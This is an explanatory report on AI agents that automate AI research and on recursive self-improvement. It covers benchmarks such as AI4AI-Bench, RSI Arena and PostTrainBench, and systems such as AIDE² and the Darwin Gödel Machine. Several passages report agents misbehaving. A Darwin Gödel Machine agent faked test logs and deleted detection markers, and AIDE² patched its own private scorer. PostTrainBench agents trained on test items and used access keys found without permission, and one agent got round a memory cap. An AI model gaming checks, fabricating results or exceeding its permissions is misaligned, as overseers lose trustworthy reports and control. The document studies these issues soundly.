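A commenter on the forum Hacker News described the fashion for *autoresearch* as reinventing hyperparameter tuning, the long-standing practice of searching for good values for settings such as the learning rate. Karpathy called the comparison short-sighted, because the agent learns as it goes and can change any of the code. He granted that it currently defaults to something like tuning without more specific instructions. For a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in *modded-nanogpt*, another project in which people compete to train small models quickly. The agent found new architectural features as well as new settings, and the record fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

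The agent did the programming in that round, but people had supplied the ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw the same dependence on people in a contest to design better optimisers. Its agents were very good at searching through settings and combining methods, but they struggled to think of new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AI4AI-Bench* to measure how often agents change more than settings. It contains ten research projects, each with its own kind of training algorithm, from teaching a chatbot people's preferences to removing surplus weights from a finished model. An agent has four hours on one processor to improve the code, and can check a quick, approximate score as often as it likes. The code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a scorer that the agent cannot consult marks the result. On some tasks both scores use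 the same data, so the final test is not fully held out.

All ten tasks use a scale where the original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Six AI systems, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent scored below the original code, even though it could check the quick score without limit.

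Using a language model, Chi and colleagues could classify 263 submissions. Of these, 141 kept the same learning procedure and changed things such as the length of training or the learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through its objective, feedback, update rule or data. These 122 averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest, but stronger systems also made such changes more often, so the gap doesn't measure how much the changes themselves helped. Only 21 submissions changed the training data, which is the kind of change that produced the largest saving among *nanochat*'s own records.

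More reasoning effort made agents more likely to change how the model learns. They did so in 8% of submissions at the lowest setting and 64% at the highest, while the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

The most drastic changes sometimes produced large gains. On a board puzzle, the original code used reinforcement learning and solved 17% of cases. The agents that reached 100% did so by generating many boards, labelling every step with the best move, and training the model to copy those moves. A program could supply the correct moves, as it could supply the answers in the bookkeeping exercises.

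### What one score reveals about other domains

A better score on general text is already a broad gain, because a base model uses the same ability to predict text in every subject. But cutting training time by 11% is only equivalent to adding about 12% more computing power. Anyone who trains with the improved recipe gets this benefit once, and further gains require new edits.

The *autoresearch* results can't show whether skill in one field transfers to another, because the agent judged every edit on the same mixed text. Someone could test this by giving the agent scores only on code, then evaluating the finished model on medical questions.

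*AI4AI-Bench* gives some evidence on whether the agents themselves can work on different problems. They could edit and run all ten projects, but the gains were uneven. When the task was training a model to write code, the best of 29 configurations raised the share of problems solved only from 12.7% to 13.8%. On competition mathematics, the best went from 43.6% to 44.9%. Each of these is the highest of 29 results, so chance alone would lift it by about two standard deviations. All ten tasks also came with working code and a numerical measure of success, and an agent asked to improve a model's legal advice would have neither.

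## AIDE²: a research agent that rewrites its own code

The agents in these experiments kept the same prompts, tools and search methods throughout. Weco AI, which sells automated research software, built AIDE², a system that changes the agent itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how AIDE² spent eight days rewriting the harness of a research agent. The rewritten agent matched or beat one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The team also tested whether the improved agent was better at making further improvements, but the results were inconclusive.

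### One loop inside another

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code for a task and a score to improve, much as Karpathy's agent does. It writes and tests new versions until it has spent a fixed dollar budget on tokens and computing, then returns the version it selects as best.

In the outer loop, a second agent edits the code of the first. It reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then writes a change to the best version so far. The system runs the changed agent on a fixed set of tasks, several times each, and keeps the change only if the agent's grade is a new record. The grade is an average:

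$$g(a)=\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_T}{T}$$

Here *a* is the inner agent, *T* is the number of tasks, and $p_t$ is the private score for task *t*. The system computes this score by testing the agent's chosen solution on data the agent has not seen.

While it works, the inner agent sees only a public score, which comes from different data than the private grade. If the task is to predict house prices, an agent that tries 200 models and returns the one with the best public score may have found a model that fits the quirks of the houses in the public data. If public scores decided which agents survived, the outer loop would favour agents that were good at finding such quirks. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the best agent so far on the public score, and only the private grade ruled them out.

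The outer loop uses the private grade about a hundred times to decide which rewrites to keep, so the grade is still not a held-out test of that loop.

Because the budget is fixed, an agent cannot raise its grade by spending more, so a higher grade means better research for the same money, at least on these tasks. Each task involves training machine-learning models, solving programming-contest problems that have no perfect answer, or improving other agents' harnesses.

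The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap Google model that did at least as well as more expensive ones at these budgets. It started as a pared-down version of AIDE, Weco's earlier research agent. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, because proposing a rewrite costs far less than testing one. The outer agent's harness was Weco's production agent, which engineers had developed over two years and which also served as the main baseline.

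### What the seven accepted rewrites changed

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-engineered agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, since a loop would keep about four useless edits in a hundred by luck.

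The most important changes were to the search policy and the memory. The starting agent kept a tree of candidate programs and always worked on the one with the highest score. On one contest problem, nearly all of its first 60 programs descended from a single draft. This works well if the first promising approach is the right one, but otherwise the agent uses its budget refining a poor one.

The agent from step 85 writes its drafts in one of five styles, such as a conservative edit, an aggressive rewrite or a combination of several solutions. Later programs inherit the style of the draft they came from. To decide which style to work on next, the agent uses UCB1, a rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In its standard form, the rule picks the style *j* with the highest value of

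$$\bar{r}_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{r}_j$ is the style's average score so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries. The second term is large for neglected styles. After 20 tries, a style with an average of 0.70 from 4 tries gets a value of 1.92, while one with an average of 0.75 from 16 tries gets 1.36, so the agent returns to the neglected one.

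In 30% of steps, the agent instead picks a style at random, favouring those that have produced the best programs. Every five steps, it also takes the best program so far and continues it in a different style. This can help it get past a plateau without discarding a good solution.

For memory, the starting agent pasted every earlier program and its output into each new prompt, so each step cost more than the last. The step-85 agent instead used a short summary of the original code and recent attempts, plus up to three recurring error messages if at least 15% of its programs had bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on one held-out benchmark and 40 to 50 times shorter on the other three. Where the budget was in dollars, the savings could pay for more experiments.

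Some of the new code has no apparent effect. The agent added a rule meant to avoid choosing programs that scored well by luck, by penalising candidates whose scores are far from the median of the best ones. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs and found that the rule had never changed a choice, because the penalty leaves the candidates in the same order. They describe the agent as complex and hard to interpret, and don't know which of its parts produce the gains.

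Another change in the step-85 agent patched one task's private scoring script, which failed on every test case whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch may also have raised the agent's grade without making it a better researcher, so it could explain part of the lead over the human-engineered agent on the selection tasks. The patch also shows that the agent's code could affect the private scoring, which the design was supposed to prevent.

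The rejected proposals included many textbook methods. Breeding separate populations of programs that occasionally exchange members lowered the grade by 0.021, and having a language model judge programs in pairs lowered it by 0.090. Combining several answers by majority vote never helped, apparently because the extra model calls used money that could have funded more search.

### Results on four held-out benchmarks

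Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks that were not used in the run, to see whether the gains carried over to other tasks. ALE-Bench consists of long programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of the 18 research tasks that its developers used to compare search strategies. The fourth benchmark is a single weather-forecasting task based on WeatherBench 2. The table gives each average with its standard error, and higher scores are better on all four.

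| Benchmark and measure | Tasks × runs | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 10 × 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile as a fraction | 22 × 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, improvement in % | 18 × 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
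| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 1 × 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both discovered agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, by at least 2.5 standard errors each time. This is good evidence that the loop found real improvements, rather than agents that scored well by chance.

It is less clear that AIDE² outperformed the human engineers. On FML-Bench, the step-85 agent and the human-engineered agent tied. On MLE-Bench, the step-85 agent's lead is about one standard error, although the step-47 agent's is larger. The lead on ALE-Bench is nearly eight standard errors, but the human-engineered agent was a weak baseline there, since it did no better than the pared-down agent that AIDE² started from.

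Much of the discovered agents' advantage over the human-engineered agent may come from cheaper steps. On ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, their prompts were 2.6 to 5.7 times shorter than the human-engineered agent's by the end of a run. FML-Bench was the only one of the four benchmarks that limited the number of steps instead of the cost, so savings on prompts could not pay for extra experiments. The discovered agents' lead disappeared on that benchmark, but it also used a different underlying model, which may explain the change. Doing the same research for less money would still be useful, but it is a different skill from having better ideas.

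The weather task was unlike any task the outer loop had used for selection. The agents had to improve the part of a forecasting model that simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The scorer compared forecasts for up to 15 days ahead with recorded weather, using four quantities such as temperature and wind. In all six of their runs, the two discovered agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods. The starting agent and the human-engineered agent each found a comparable solution in at most one of three runs, which explains their large standard errors.

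If two equally good agents had three runs each and four successes between them, the chance that the first succeeded three times and the second once would be about one in five. Together, the two discovered agents succeeded in all six of their runs, and the two others in at most two of six. If the agents were equally good, a gap that large would occur about 3% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but it concerns one discovery on one problem. Like the selection tasks, this task came with working code and a numerical score, so the result does not show what the agents could do in a field without them.

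These tests measure whether a research agent works on new tasks. They cannot show transfer within a model, because AIDE² never changed a model's weights. The new harness also helped models other than the one it was selected with. With a larger budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench in the step-85 harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796 in the starting harness. Some of that difference comes from another repair, since 48 of the starting agent's runs stopped early when their prompts exceeded the model's limit.

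The new harness made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance on MLE-Bench. A harness can help a model use what it already knows, but a stronger model may need less of this help. Gains would accumulate in the models themselves only if the improved agent found better ways to train the next model, which was not part of this experiment.

All of this evidence comes from Weco, which has an interest in the result. Its commercial research engine uses the AIDE algorithm, according to the product's *Overview*. Other groups developed the benchmarks, which leaves less room to pick favourable tests, although Weco built the weather task from WeatherBench 2. To show that its human-engineered agent was a strong baseline, Weco compared it with six others on FML-Bench, where it narrowly came first. Weco left out the agent that FML-Bench's developers had introduced with the benchmark, because it reasoned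 that the other agents should have been developed independently of the benchmark.

### Fewer faulty speedups

A loop that selects agents by their scores could easily produce agents that cheat. Srikanth and colleagues tested for cheating on KernelBench, a set of tasks in which an agent writes kernels, low-level programs that each run one neural network operation on a graphics processor. AIDE² had not used tasks of this type to select agents.

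The agent sees how much faster its kernel runs in isolation. The researchers then use the kernel to train a real model, either a language model or one of two image models, and measure the speedup again. They count a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speedup, or crashed, in real training.

By this measure, the starting agent hacked the reward in 21 of 38 combinations of kernel and training run (55%), the step-47 agent in 15 (39%), the step-85 agent in 12 (32%) and the human-engineered agent in 15 (39%). The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, but the step-85 agent's lead of three cases over the human-engineered agent could easily be chance.

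Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's first report in July, gives rates of 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the step-85 agent and 42% for the human-engineered one. The September paper reports a similar improvement, but its rate for the starting agent differs by eight percentage points, which is more than the step-85 agent's lead over the human-engineered agent in that paper.

The test does not distinguish cheating from ordinary overfitting. A kernel that happens to suit the test input but runs slowly in a real model counts as reward hacking, even if the agent wrote it without trying to exploit the test. The private grade selects against overfitting, so a lower rate of reward hacking is a plausible side effect of the outer loop's design. Whenever the step-85 agent requests code, it also adds a reminder that hidden data will decide the score, which may have helped. Srikanth and colleagues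 could not tell which of the rewrites had reduced the rate.

### The ignition test

Throughout the main run, the outer agent was the human-engineered one. It improved another agent seven times, but its own ability to make improvements did not change. Srikanth and colleagues call the run recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. The run does not meet the stricter definition of recursive improvement, in which the improvements make the system better at producing further improvements.

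The difference matters for the claim of acceleration because improvements tend to get harder to find. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in the first six steps and only five in the remaining 93. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much searching as the one before, progress accelerates only if the improver becomes more than 1.5 times as fast with each improvement. An improver that stays the same can still find many improvements, but they would arrive more and more slowly without more computing power.

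Srikanth and colleagues therefore put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-engineered agent, in what they call the ignition test. Each agent drove three separate runs of 50 steps. All six runs started with the step-47 agent as the inner agent, so in three of them the agent was working on a copy of itself.

The runs led by the step-47 agent ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for those led by the human-engineered agent. The average came close to its final level after about 20 steps with the step-47 agent and about 40 with the human-engineered agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive and conclude only that the step-47 agent was not obviously worse at the job.

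An improver that was twice as fast would be important evidence for acceleration, but three runs are too few to establish it. By a common rule of thumb, a reliable comparison of two averages needs about

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs on each side, where σ is the usual spread between runs and δ is the difference that the researchers want to detect. A difference as large as the spread takes about 16 runs on each side, and one half as large takes 64. At the pace of the main run, each would last about four days. Srikanth and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would be prohibitively expensive, partly because they would also have to test each final agent on separate benchmarks.

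Noise is a particular problem in a system with two loops. Both the inner agent's search and the scoring of its solutions vary from run to run. If a useless rewrite gets a high grade by chance, the outer loop builds all its later edits on it. Srikanth and colleagues note that differences of 0.004 to 0.007 are small compared with the variation between runs. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by only about 0.011 each on average.

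The final grades may also not distinguish a good improver from an excellent one. Both averages in the ignition test ended near 0.78, and so did the main run. This may be a ceiling, the most Gemini 3 Flash can score on those tasks at those budgets, whatever its harness. If so, an excellent improver would end with about the same grade as a good one, only sooner. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a method that University of Cambridge researchers developed with NVIDIA and Flower Labs to avoid such ceilings.

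The test also included no runs led by the pared-down starting agent. The two sides differed only in the outer agent's harness, so the underlying model they shared may supply most of the good ideas in either case. If the starting agent had also reached 0.78, the harness would hardly matter for this job. If it had done much worse, the rewrites would have made the agent better at making improvements, even without overtaking the engineers.

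Putting the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop reaches L2, inherited process revision, on the four levels of evidence, although people had to make the switch. The ignition test was meant to show L3, verified improver gain, but did not. Weco uses its own scale, on which ignition is Level 2. According to Noqta, Weco claims only Level 1, a sustained net improvement, and does not believe its present system is near an intelligence explosion.

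### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier system that did let the improver change during the run. A coding agent edits its own code, the new version attempts a programming benchmark, and that version may then make edits of its own. The system is named after the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the newer system uses benchmark tests instead.

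AIDE² always edits the best agent so far, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks the next version to modify partly at random, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, so a weaker version can lead to a stronger one. The score dropped twice along the line of versions that led to its final agent.

After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the rate from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models stayed fixed, as in AIDE². The gains came from changes such as more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not seen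 during development, though the agent developed on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. Its gains soon tapered off, while the self-editing version continued to improve. This supports recursion more strongly than the ignition test does, but the original agent was easier to improve on than the production system that Weco's discovered agent had to beat. It was deliberately basic, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files, so it had plenty of room to get better at making improvements.

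The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving its own code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a measure of how productive a whole family of related agents is, because an agent's own test score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

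The system also showed why an agent should not control its own test. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent sometimes faked a log of tests it had never run, then took the log as proof that its changes worked. When the researchers rewarded it for avoiding such fabrications, some versions deleted the markers that the scorer used to detect them.

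An agent that gets better at a task other than programming, such as writing poetry, does not thereby get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the improvement procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. The agent developed aids such as a lasting memory and a record of its past performance. The researchers then took improvement procedures developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and used them to build agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The procedures were still effective, and based on a comparison, the researchers attributed nearly all of the benefit to them rather than to the task-solving code that came with them.

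That is evidence that skill at improving agents can carry over to a new field, and it is more direct than the evidence from AIDE². It still comes from fixed models and fixed tests, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the improvements accelerate.

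## RSI Arena: ten agents each train a language model

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved the code around models whose weights never changed. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study that began in late September 2026, ten agents each changed the weights of the same base model by post-training it. Each agent was a different frontier model, and the ten included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

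The base model, from NVIDIA, has about 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Each agent had six days, $300 of credit for its own thinking and 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). All ten shared a cluster of 64 processors and used the same harness. Two joined about two days late.

Karpathy's agent had one number to improve, whereas these agents were told only to train the strongest model they could and warned that hidden tests and human judges would assess it. The instruction named no benchmark, partly to discourage reward hacking, and didn't mention safety. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit.

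The ten agents settled on similar training methods. All began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and most took their examples from the public Tülu 3 collection. Six then used preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Four also generated training data with models and checked it automatically. GLM-5.3, for example, sampled answers to 14,949 mathematics problems and kept the correct ones.

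Two agents found benchmark questions in the public data and removed them without being told to look. Huang and colleagues later searched 37 million training records for test questions. They found some that had come in with public datasets, but no agent had trained on a benchmark's test set.

### How much of the gap the agents closed

NVIDIA had already made its own assistant from the same base model. Huang and colleagues therefore measured how far each agent's model had moved from the base model's score towards that of NVIDIA's assistant:

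$$g = 100\times\frac{s_{\text{agent's model}}-s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{NVIDIA}}-s_{\text{base}}}$$

On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the base model scored 15.0, NVIDIA's assistant 33.3 and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra 27.7. Astra's model therefore closed 69% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant (12.7 of 18.3 points). A model's overall figure is the median of these percentages over the 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA's assistant led the base model by more than 10 points.

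| Agent | GPU-hours used | Median gap closed | Human rating | Help with harmful requests (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 | 34.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 | 1.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 | 43.6 |
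| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 | 31.4 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 | 12.2 |
| *NVIDIA's assistant* | – | 100% | 1,094 | 1.0 |
| *Base model* | – | 0% | – | 16.9 |

Every agent produced a working assistant, and Astra's was clearly the best on the benchmarks. It closed a median of 76% of the gap, but its results varied widely. It closed 116% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and only 14% on HMMT, a mathematics contest. The ten models were scored on 12 benchmarks, and only 10 of the 120 scores beat NVIDIA's.

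Part of the progress comes from learning to end an answer and state it in the expected form, which has little to do with knowledge or reasoning. The base model had never learned to end an answer, and it scored 14.6% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give 25%. Step's model scored 2.3% on the same test because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required last line.

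The top of the scale, set by NVIDIA's assistant, is also lower than it could be. The assistant can reason at length before it answers, but Huang and colleagues switched this off to match most of the agents' models, which answer without it. With reasoning on, the assistant scores 74.7 on IFBench instead of 33.3. Measured against that higher score, Astra's model closed 21% of the gap.

### Contest mathematics and ordinary questions

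The model that Muse Spark 1.3 trained scored 66.7% on AIME 2026, another mathematics contest, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's assistant. This was by far the best result of the ten, but human judges ranked the model eighth.

The judges were visitors to a conference and to a website. Each asked a question, read two anonymous answers side by side and voted for one. From the votes, Huang and colleagues calculated ratings in which a lead of *d* points means that a model should win a share

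$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the votes, or 64% for a lead of 100 points.

Muse Spark trained its model on long chains of reasoning, which helped the model with contest problems. On everyday questions, the reasoning sometimes used up the whole length limit, and the website had to force a final answer. Overall, scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, had a correlation of only 0.10 with the human ratings, compared with 0.95 for WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' questions.

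The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner, so the main ratings adjust for length and formatting. Astra's model and NVIDIA's assistant are tied after that adjustment, but the evidence for a tie is weak because the 95% interval for NVIDIA's rating runs from 990 to 1,200. The adjustment may also hide some real differences in quality, if longer answers won because they were more complete. In 65 direct comparisons of NVIDIA's assistant with later versions of Astra's model, voters chose NVIDIA's assistant 39 times and Astra's model 18 times.

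The models differed most on safety. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, and the models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse Spark all gave more than the base model. Grok's and Muse Spark's models refused about as often as the base model (63% and 64% of the time, against 61%), but when the base model didn't refuse, its answers were rarely coherent enough to be useful. So these two models were more dangerous mainly because they were more competent. Gemini's model also refused less often, 54% of the time. NVIDIA's assistant refused 99% of the requests.

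### What took up the agents' time

The argument that models could train away their own weaknesses assumes that agents can find faults in training runs. The agents in RSI Arena ran into many such faults. Kimi K3 spent its first 13 hours on setup and memory errors. GLM-5.3 gave up on a standard training program after seven hours and 39 test jobs, and wrote a replacement that ran about seven times faster. Four agents filled their disk allowance at least once, which made jobs fail.

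The base model's failure to end its answers caused trouble for all ten agents. Grok 4.7 noticed within five minutes that this happened because the special token that marks the end of a turn had never been trained. MiMo-V2.6-Pro typed that token into one of its own commands, which cut off its message halfway, and it wrote itself a note never to type the token again.

Other faults were harder to see. Step 5 Preview found that two of its supposedly new models were unchanged copies of an old one. Training had crashed, but the system had recorded the jobs as finished. MiniMax M3.1 Flash's submissions had a broken conversation format for almost 18 hours.

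Huang and colleagues had to step in once, because the agents were reserving far more ordinary memory than they needed. The agents faced no penalty for this, but it left graphics processors idle while other agents' jobs waited. The researchers capped the memory at 64 GB per graphics processor. A minute later, Grok went from requesting one processor with 80 GB to requesting two with a total of 120 GB, which was within the cap.

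Most of these faults could have come up whatever the model was learning. The agents were less good at judging their own models. Gemini ended its work when its model answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test Gemini had assembled. On the independent benchmarks, the model closed only 41% of the gap.

### More GPU-hours, no better models

Agents that used more computing power did not tend to train better models, which suggests that computing power was not the main limit. The rank correlation (ρ) was −0.01 between GPU-hours and benchmark progress and −0.21 between GPU-hours and human ratings, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. Gemini used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of Muse Spark and DeepSeek, which used about 1,000 each.

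Gemini was the only agent that chose to stop long before the deadline, after 12 hours. Grok ran out of credit for its own thinking at hour 102, with 698 GPU-hours left. Muse Spark worked until the deadline, and the other seven finished within the last 16 hours.

The correlation of −0.01 across ten different agents can't show that computing power doesn't matter. With so few agents, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6 could easily produce that result. The agents also differ in skill, which affects both how much computing they use and how well they do. A capable agent may need few attempts, while a weaker one spends hundreds of GPU-hours on runs that fail, and this could hide a real benefit from extra computing. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to give the same agent several different budgets and repeat each run. The agents also couldn't all have used their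 full allowances, which totalled 10,000 GPU-hours, because 64 processors provide only 9,216 in six days. One of Kimi's jobs waited in the queue for almost 31 hours.

The agent Astra used 761 GPU-hours, but by its own account, the jobs that produced its final model took only 8.7 of them. The rest went to evaluation, other experiments and larger training runs that it never submitted. It chose its final model at hour 43 and found nothing it considered better in the remaining four days.

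### Three more days, with users' votes

In the second stage, each agent received the answers and votes from every comparison involving its own model (213 to 276 per agent). It had three days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve the model. Eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's assistant in the adjusted human ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Benchmark results hardly changed, and the share of the benchmark gap the models had closed rose by a median of 2 percentage points. Models that gained more in human ratings did not tend to gain more on benchmarks.

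DeepSeek's model had been the least popular in the first stage, when its median answer was 61 tokens long. Its median answer then grew to 508 tokens, and it gained 172 points. One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and pushed its model towards longer answers. Agents also used the feedback to find real faults in their models' responses, such as incomplete answers and unnecessary refusals, and Step's model gained 98 points without writing longer answers.

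The feedback may explain less of these gains than it seems to, because no comparison group worked for three more days without the votes. MiniMax M3.1 Flash came closest to being one, since it didn't train on any of its comparisons, and its model still gained 68 points. But that model lost 18 points on benchmarks, largely because its answers no longer followed the required format, and its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

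All ten gains also depend on the rating of NVIDIA's assistant, which joined the first round of voting halfway through. If that first rating was 28 points too high by chance, which is well within its margin of error, only five of the ten agents made any progress.

Astra's model again had the best benchmark result, closing 87% of the gap, up from 76%. Most of the increase comes from IFBench, where the model followed about 11 more of the 300 instructions than before. If its IFBench score had stayed the same, the median would have been 77%.

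### One benchmark at a time

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) sets a narrower task. An agent receives a base model with at most about four billion weights, one processor for ten hours, and the name of the benchmark that will score the result. A complete test pairs each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 runs.

The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the developers' official assistants averaged 51.1%. But the untrained models reached 18.1% when Rank and colleagues used a plain prompt with a few worked examples. The untrained models could therefore already do much of what the agents trained them to do.

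The average also hides large differences between subjects. Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 1.5% to 75.9% on a test of function calling, which requires a model to write a correctly formed command for another program. Another agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this test, compared with 67% for Google's own assistant version. On graduate-level science questions, however, most agents' models still scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

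Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, a summary of the benchmark, describes the average as reflecting broad post-training competence. That claim is about the agent, which has to handle seven different subjects. Each model it trains specialises in one subject and is tested only on that subject.

Telling agents which benchmark counts also lets them cheat on it. Some trained on the test questions, and some submitted a finished assistant they had downloaded. Others used access keys they found to generate training data without permission. A language model checked whether agents had broken the rules on test data and substituted models, and any agent caught doing so received the untrained model's score.

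Human know-how still helps on this benchmark. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents ready-made procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. GPT-5.4's average rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and the average of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. GPT-5.4's gain is fairly uncertain, because Rank and colleagues had measured the same model at 20.2% without the procedures. The two baselines differ by 3 points, almost as much as the 3.7-point gain.

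In Yu and colleagues' records, the changes most often linked to improvements made the training more like the test, for example by finding similar questions or changing the format in which the model read and answered them. This is sensible when the benchmark is known in advance, but the agents in RSI Arena had no known benchmark to match.

### Four copies of one agent, and one general model

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to train a single model that was good at six kinds of task. The copies worked as a team for 104 hours, each with eight processors, and started from Qwen3-4B-Base. They could see their scores on one set of tests, but didn't know about a second set that covered the same six skills with different questions.

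On the visible tests, the team's model averaged 67.3, against 66.5 for Qwen's own assistant. The table gives the scores on the hidden ones.

| Skill | Base model | Agents' model | Qwen's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 |
| Logic | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 |
| Code | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 |
| Following instructions | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
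| Mean | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The hidden tests were properly held out, so this is good evidence that the gains were real. The results don't show whether training on one skill improved another, because the agents trained on all six. The agents' model has the same mean score as Qwen's assistant partly because it did so well at multi-step action, which was tested in a simulation of household chores. Over the other five skills it averages 42.9, against 44.1 for Qwen's assistant. A version of the same Qwen model that reasons before answering scores 63.0 on the hidden tests, far ahead of both.

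Zhou and colleagues also recorded the team's progress against its spending, which shows the effect of more computing better than a comparison of ten different agents does. More computing raised this team's score, but each further point became much more expensive. The best score on the visible tests reached about 50 after $1,100 of computing and agent fees, and about 60 after $2,400. The last six points cost roughly another $8,000.

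Zhou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a lack of varied ideas. Within the first hour, all four agents had chosen the same public collection of worked reasoning as their main data source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in their first mixtures. None of them ran a controlled comparison with another source. One agent later tried starting again with different data, but its new model was worse than the team's best and the agent abandoned the attempt. The agents also took little care over whether the answers in their data were correct. One noticed that some looked like noise and planned a filter, but never ran it.

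They did solve at least one difficult problem. One agent found that its model often repeated itself endlessly when it always chose the most likely next token, as it did in most of the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't fix this, because the model picked its tokens partly at random during training and rarely got stuck. The agent made the model always choose the most likely token in a quarter of its training attempts, so that the loops appeared and earned no reward. Together with a new set of training problems, this change raised the average from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents copied it within hours.

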